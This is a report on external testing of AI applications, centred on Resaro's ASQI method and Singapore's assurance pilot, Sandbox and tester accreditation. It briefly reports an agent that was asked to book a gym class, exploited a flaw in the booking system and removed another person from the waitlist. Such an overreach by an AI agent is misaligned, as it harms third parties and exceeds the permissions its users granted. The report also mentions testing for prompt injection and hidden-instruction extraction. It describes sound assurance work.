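A published standard could settle some of the arguments about boundaries. Resaro reports that ASQI is "currently being prepared for standardisation" at ETSI, one of three European standards bodies recognised by the EU. The work seems to be at an early stage. ETSI's flyer about its working group on AI testing lists publications on test methods for machine learning, documentation and continuous auditing, but does not mention ASQI. Another group may be handling it. Until ETSI publishes something, a buyer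 who writes ASQI into a contract is citing one company's method.

Hallensleben also chairs the committee on AI at the other two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, so Resaro knows the process well. The company would benefit commercially if its method became the standard, although its competitors could then use the method too. Resaro's *New whitepaper released* lists the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, among the frameworks ASQI can support. Good grades alone would not prove that a system complies with the law.

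### A chatbot about crime statistics

The most detailed example of ASQI in use comes from Germany. For years the interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg had published its crime figures as a PDF of several hundred pages. In 2026 it wanted citizens to be able to ask a RAG chatbot about them instead. The ministry brought in Resaro to test a tool that the ministry would run itself, as GovTech had done with Appraiser. The subject was sensitive, the chatbot was open to the public, and a state election was weeks away.

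Partnership on AI and Resaro describe twelve quality indicators for the chatbot. They covered:

- factual accuracy
- robustness, including repeated questions, odd spellings and questions outside its subject
- safety, including bias, stereotypes and toxic replies
- security, including prompt injections, which are messages written to override a system's instructions
- efficiency

The twelve grades were the core of the recommendation to the minister on whether to launch the chatbot. Ministry staff also looked at individual questions to see where the chatbot failed and whether those failures mattered. Using both was sensible, because a minister has no time to read hundreds of answers, and a letter grade cannot show whether the errors concern murder figures or bicycle thefts.

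The chatbot went live on a new website, sicher-bw.de, which Euro Security's *Police crime statistics for 2025* (2026) covered on 19 February, 17 days before the election. The ministry's own account, published in June in its police magazine, DPZ's *Die Polizei-Zeitschrift Baden-Württemberg* (2026), calls the chatbot, Poli, the centrepiece of the site and presents the site as a contribution to the fight against disinformation. In the article, the project leader recalls an ambitious timetable and new problems with data protection, IT security and especially AI. The article mentions neither Resaro nor any test results. Resaro names the state only in a caption and never names the chatbot, but the two descriptions match so closely that Poli is almost certainly the system it tested.

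Resaro states that its results gave the minister a solid basis for the decision and that the chatbot has since "performed in line with expectations". That is the tester's judgement of a system it helped to approve. Neither Resaro nor the magazine gives an error rate from real use. Resaro also has not published the twelve grades or said what minimums the ministry set and when it set them. The timing matters because a buyer who sets the minimums after seeing the results can adjust them to fit a planned launch.

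Crime statistics are fairly easy to test a chatbot on, since the correct figures are in the ministry's report. For example, the number of offences in 2025 was about 522,000. But Poli is also supposed to help people interpret the figures, which is harder to grade. Total offences fell by 5.7% in 2025, while domestic violence rose to a ten-year high of around 17,400 cases. If someone asks whether the state is becoming safer, a reply that mentions only the fall in total offences is accurate but misleading. It would be a serious problem if a government chatbot tended to leave out bad news just before an election. Resaro includes bias in its list, without specifying there whether the testers looked for this kind.

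### Faithful answers from the wrong sources

Resaro's second case shows why separate grades are useful to engineers. A legal research platform used a RAG system to answer lawyers' questions from national legislation and court decisions. Resaro checked whether the answers were correct and complete, whether they stayed stable when questions were reworded or contained typos, and whether users could extract confidential material such as the system's hidden instructions.

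The system scored high on faithfulness but often failed to find the most relevant sources. An answer can be faithful to its sources and still wrong, as with the outdated record in the FinMate example. For instance, the system might summarise a court decision perfectly but miss a later one that overturned it. This is arguably more dangerous than citing an invented case, because a lawyer who checks the citation will find that the case exists.

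Resaro argues that testing only the final answers could not have given such a deep diagnosis. Comparing them with reference answers would have shown that something was missing, but not whether the search or the language model was at fault, which the operator needed to know to fix the system. Resaro gives no scores for this case and does not report whether the search later improved.

### Missed findings in chest X-rays

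In the third case, a healthcare provider wanted AI to pick out abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could review them sooner. Resaro compared the system with a practising radiologist and examined the balance between false alarms and missed abnormalities.

An invented example shows why that balance matters more than overall accuracy. Of 1,000 X-rays, 100 are abnormal. On a cautious setting, the system flags 98 of the abnormal ones and 300 of the normal ones, so it is right 70% of the time. On a stricter setting, it flags 85 abnormal and 45 normal ones, and is right 94% of the time. A buyer who asks only for high accuracy would choose the stricter setting, even though it misses 15 patients instead of two. A grade for such a system therefore applies only to the setting the tester used.

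Resaro's website for *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* lists, among the case studies' findings, that a system can meet accuracy targets and still miss too many abnormalities. The full report gives this only as a general warning and does not say that the system it tested had this fault. The evaluation informed the launch of a pilot at a local clinic.

### Writing grades into a tender

Each of these cases concerns a single system that an organisation was already building, running or planning to use. None shows a buyer choosing between vendors, although Resaro's argument starts from that problem. The cases support using ASQI to find faults and prepare a launch decision. Whether it would make vendors compete on quality is still untested.

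A public tender would be a good place to try this. A ministry could publish the intended use, the indicators and the minimum grades before any vendor bids, then have an outside firm run the same tests on every product. Vendors would know what they had to achieve, and a losing bidder could see why it lost. The ministry would have to keep the test questions secret until the tests were over.

Public buyers would probably still need an overall score. EU procurement law generally requires them to announce how much weight each criterion will carry, and they usually add up the points. They could first exclude products that miss any of the minimum grades, then compare the rest on price and the remaining differences in quality. That way, a product with a dangerous D could not make up for it with good grades elsewhere.

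Cost is the harder problem. If five vendors bid and each product took as long to test as FinMate, the testing firm would need 600 hours. Sharing indicators and test code across the products would reduce that figure, perhaps by a lot, because they would all have to do the same job. The expense could be well worth it for a hospital network or a national tax office, but a small town buying a website chatbot might pay more for the tests than for the chatbot.

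## Building a market for AI testing in Singapore

A bank that wants an outside firm to test its loan assistant needs more than a budget. It has to be able to tell a competent tester from an incompetent one. The tester needs access to the assistant and to enough of the bank's data. If two firms use different methods, the bank cannot compare their results. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* names similar requirements for a working market: agreed criteria, methods, qualified providers and access to systems. Since 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have set up programmes that address most of them:

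| What the market needs | Singapore's programme | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who want tests | Global AI Assurance Pilot, followed by a permanent Sandbox | 30 applications by May 2026 |
| Access to systems | The same two programmes, by agreement between deployer and tester | Case by case |
| Agreed methods | Two Starter Kits and a proposed international standard | Kits in use, standard under discussion |
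| Testers who can be trusted | AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Five accredited firms |

None of these programmes obliges anybody to buy a test.

### Free tools and Resaro's membership

The AI Verify Foundation had about 200 member organisations in 2025. Resaro is a founding member in the premier tier. The foundation maintains two open-source toolkits. AI Verify tests conventional models, such as those that classify images or predict a number from a table. Project Moonshot, which came out as an open beta in May 2024, tests language models. Resaro contributed new testing algorithms to version 2.0 of AI Verify and tried early versions of Moonshot as a design partner.

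Chin said in the announcement of this work that such tools help in "levelling the playing field". She means that they help AI companies "to innovate responsibly and compliantly". A start-up that cannot afford an outside tester can at least run the free tools, and a large competitor can run the same checks.

The argument also suits Resaro's business. Moonshot is modular, so Resaro can add its own benchmarks and metrics for a particular client. A company that has run the free checks and wants a test built around its own loan documents is a likely customer. Chin could still be right, but the free checks only partly level the field, because they cover general risks and tailored tests still cost money.

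### What happened in the pilot

IMDA and the foundation launched the pilot in February 2025, and by May it included 17 organisations paired with 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, some pairs found each other and the foundation matched the rest. Each application had to use a language or multimodal model and be live or intended for launch. An outside tester had to test the whole application, and checking the underlying model or the company's paperwork did not count. Resaro tested FinMate and a confidential application at the drug company MSD.

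Nine of the applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve had a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or acts on the output, and twelve served the organisation's own staff. The pilot is therefore most informative about tools whose mistakes an employee could catch. Only three applications used agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

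The most common worry was inaccuracy, in 15 of the 17 applications. Testers rarely used standard benchmarks except to look for offensive or unsafe content, because no public benchmark contains the right answers about one company's documents. They had to find or create suitable test data instead, which AI Verify Foundation lists as a difficulty in 13 cases. Confidentiality rules hindered testing in five cases, as did slow or limited connections to the application.

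Changi General Hospital's application shows what a tester can do with good access. The application summarises medical reports and recommends how often a patient should come back for checks. In addition to comparing the final summary with a doctor's, the tester, Softserve, checked the facts the model had extracted from the reports against the correct ones. It then ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see what recommendation should follow. If a recommendation was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

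Most of the tests were small. Many used a few hundred test cases and took 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks, somewhat less than FinMate's. To be 99.99% sure of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI gives in a guest article in the pilot report. The chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 63% with 10,000 prompts and 3% with 300. Missing such a failure may be acceptable for a tool that drafts emails for bank staff to review, but it is less acceptable for a public chatbot that answers health questions, like the one run by another of the pilot's deployers.

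IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but the pilot therefore cannot show how many of the 17 applications did well, or whether any deployer fixed or withdrew one because of a test. It does show that outsiders can test live products within a few weeks, and where they run into difficulty.

### From pilot to Sandbox

In July 2025 the pilot became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which has no end date. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. Taking part does not bring regulatory approval.

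*Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that the programme tested 30 applications from 14 sectors between February 2025 and May 2026. That count appears to include the pilot's 17, which would leave 13 for the following year, a slower pace. But the Sandbox is also more selective, accepting only applications that add something new to what IMDA and the foundation know. A second bank with an ordinary loan assistant might not get in. This rule makes sense for a programme meant to develop methods and introduce testers to customers. It also means most companies will have to buy their tests elsewhere, and the Sandbox's numbers don't show how many do.

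### Agreeing on methods

IMDA turned the pilot's lessons into a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines on what to test and how. The consultation draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and vulnerability to prompts written to defeat the safeguards. More than 60 companies commented on the draft, and in January IMDA released the current version, 1.0, as *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

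On 14 October 2026, IMDA added a second kit for agents. Its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waitlist. A tester who looked only at the outcome might have passed the agent. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the kit therefore also checks which tools the agent used, what information it opened, and whether it stayed within its permissions. This requires detailed logs, so outsiders will need more access to test agents than to test chatbots. Testers in four of the pilot's cases already lacked such detail.

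Singapore also wants other countries to adopt common testing methods. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls the first international standard for testing generative AI. The standard would cover benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Some pilot participants wanted such standards to ensure that two testers examining the same system reach the same result, which is a demanding goal. The pilot did not try this. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot, but PRISM Eval attacked it with hostile prompts while Guardrails AI simulated different kinds of traveller. Giving two firms the same application and instructions would cost little, and buyers would learn more about the state of the field from a large disagreement than from another case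 study.

### Accreditation begins

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. According to EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, the AI Verify Foundation's reason for the programme was that nobody had clearly defined what makes an AI testing firm qualified, so capable firms were hard to identify. Resaro had wanted something similar. In the foundation's *What's next?*, the company's Miguel Fernandes says formal accreditation of vendors and their test methods could help ensure "a common standard of assessment".

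Accreditation has begun, and Resaro has received it. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists the first five accredited firms, announced on 14 October, as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five names also appear among the pilot's testers.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the requirements for accreditation. Assessors check the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. They also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work. The firm must commit to doing business in Singapore. Applying is free, and firms must renew their accreditation after 12 months. The foundation may introduce accredited firms to customers and invite them to help develop standards.

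Accreditation applies to the tester and does not certify any product. Ng said that firms earn accreditation for specific competencies, so a bank that wants an agent tested should ask whether Resaro's accreditation covers agents. The foundation adds that an assessment covers a defined set of risks at one point in time, and that the buyer remains responsible for the risks it accepts.

### Why few organisations buy tests

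Competent testers still need customers, but Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that demand for external assurance is low. Pratt wrote the article for Partnership on AI after a March 2026 summit in Glasgow, where 52% of participants at a workshop named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps. Customers requested monitoring after launch less than any other service.

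Partnership on AI and Resaro trace the shortage to limited awareness of risk, fragmented regulation and restricted access. These problems reinforce one another. A manager who has not heard of retrieval failures won't pay to test for them. A company that sells in several countries may not know which country's rules a test should satisfy. Even a buyer who wants testing may be unable to give testers access to the system, because the vendor fears exposing trade secrets.

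The proposed remedies include writing assurance into government purchasing and funding rules. This could be powerful because a vendor that wants the contract has to agree to the test, which addresses both demand and access. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* describes a milder UK government plan to build AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool, into public procurement. Self-assessment costs a small vendor little, but it isn't third-party testing.

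Insurance is a slower remedy. An insurer could offer the bank a lower premium if an outside firm has tested its assistant. But the insurer first needs reliable tests to judge the risk, so the testing market has to develop before insurance can do much for it, as Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* acknowledges. Insurance also mainly deals with legal liability, as the paper notes, so a chatbot that wastes citizens' time may never lead to a claim.

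Resaro presents testing as a way to launch sooner. In May 2025, it held a forum with Temasek titled "Assurance for Rapid AI Adoption", which brought together 35 leaders from government, industry, academia and civil society. Resaro describes the resulting report as a synthesis of themes and tensions, without a consensus. A year later, on the day after Teo announced accreditation, Resaro and Partnership on AI held a closed-door session for about 45 senior practitioners. Chin spoke there with Jasmin Lau, Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, and Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI's chief executive. Resaro reports that Lau encouraged early adopters to share what they learn across sectors, but does not report Chin's remarks. Lau's advice could raise awareness at little expense. A law firm would benefit from hearing how a hospital's search tool failed, for example, but only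 if the hospital is willing to admit the failure.

### Who pays the tester

Third-party testing is supposed to remove a conflict of interest, which is partly why Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, designed their assurance framework for third parties. But an outside firm is usually paid by the organisation whose system it tests, and hopes to be hired again. Clients can avoid a firm known for harsh reports. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

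The conflict is weaker when a deployer pays to test a product it is considering buying, because it wants to know about the faults. It is stronger when a vendor pays, because a good report helps the vendor sell. In five of the pilot's 17 cases, including FinMate, the organisation under test intended its product for business clients. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for Partnership on AI, Dias distinguishes external assessors under contract to the developer or deployer from independent organisations such as universities and civil society groups. By that definition, Resaro is external but not fully independent.

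Resaro also helps make the rules for its own market. It contributed to the foundation's tools and took part in the pilot whose lessons went into the Starter Kit, which assessors now use to judge testing firms. IMDA worked with Resaro on the Singapore Airlines test to produce a method that later testers could follow. Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards committee on AI, sits on the working group listed in Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, along with people from government, civil society, Microsoft and other assurance companies. The Singapore government owns Temasek, which set up Resaro, and a government body's subsidiary accredits Resaro. A buyer would want to know what stake, if any, Temasek now holds in the company.

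None of this is evidence that Resaro has softened a report or that the foundation favoured it. Standards written without testers would probably be unworkable, and few people outside these firms have tested many live AI products. A subtler danger is that people who sell a certain kind of test may sincerely come to believe that everyone needs it, and a standard based on it would then keep out cheaper or better methods.

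Accreditation addresses only part of the objection. The foundation's published criteria cover competence, track record, finances and operations, but not independence from clients. The UK has considered accreditation by its national accreditation service, which would also examine impartiality, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. Singapore could add a similar check at the first renewals in 2027, for instance by asking how much of a firm's income comes from its largest client and whether the firm tests systems it helped to design.

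Professional standards could go further. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers, protected channels for whistleblowers, peer review and published disciplinary decisions. These measures would give testers reason to fear the consequences of a dishonest report as well as the loss of a client. But they depend on somebody noticing the dishonesty, which is difficult when most test results stay private.

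Published methods help outsiders judge whether a test was sensible, and the pilot and Sandbox have produced a useful collection of them. But some of the pilot's testers worried about revealing too much of their proprietary approach, and a firm can use a good method and still report its results unfairly. The foundation would provide a stronger safeguard by rechecking a random sample of each accredited firm's tests in confidence, but it would need to see the results, which it declined to do in the pilot.

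### Testing without a legal duty

At the Glasgow workshop, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation as a promising way to raise demand, more than chose any other measure. DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, similarly found that assurance providers thought regulators could help drive demand for their services. Both groups include people who would gain from compulsory testing, so their support is weak evidence that it is needed.

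Better evidence comes from what companies do. One practitioner Dias interviewed said that in developing countries, mainly companies with international clients have their AI assessed, because of rules elsewhere such as the EU AI Act. In the Singapore pilot, there were concerns that nine of the applications could break existing regulations or internal compliance rules. A bank that gives unsuitable investment advice is in trouble even if a machine wrote it. Voluntary testing can therefore work where older laws already make failure expensive. It is less likely to reach a product whose mistakes harm people who have no contract with the deployer and no regulator to complain to.

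A legal duty to test would cover those products, but it could make the payment problem worse. A company that buys a test voluntarily usually wants to learn something from it, while one that buys a test only because the law requires it may look for the cheapest firm that will pass its product. If Singapore made testing compulsory before it had rules on independence, it could end up with many more reports and less reason to trust them. Starting with high-risk public contracts would be safer, because the government could choose the tester itself.

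### Small firms and poorer countries

In the pilot report, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complains of the "cost and complexity" of testing for organisations without language-model experts or large security budgets. Free accreditation lowers the cost of becoming a tester, but a small company must still pay for the 50 to 100 hours of work. Open-source software reduces that cost only slightly if most of the time goes into deciding what to test and preparing the data.

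Drawing partly on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America, Dias finds that the same difficulties are more severe in developing countries. Many of the practitioners saw the lack of computing power as a major obstacle. Dias cites HELM, a Stanford project that compared 30 language models. It spent $38,001 on access to the closed models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. But few deployers need to compare 30 models, and the FinMate test needed little computing. For application-level testing, skilled people are probably scarcer than computing power, and Dias reports that many of them leave for better-paid jobs in richer countries.

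Tests from elsewhere may also miss local concerns. A widely used set of questions about bias does not cover caste, so evaluators in India had to check the questions by hand, add and remove some, translate them into seven languages and verify the translations before testing. Overly demanding accreditation could make matters worse. Dias warns that strict professional standards can drive local assessors out of business, because they often lack internationally recognised credentials. Singapore's requirements for a track record and stable finances are reasonable for a bank choosing a supplier, but a new firm in Nairobi might struggle to meet them. It could still learn a good deal from the Sandbox's case studies, which are free and describe how other testers built their data, though it would need Swahili speakers to write its own data.
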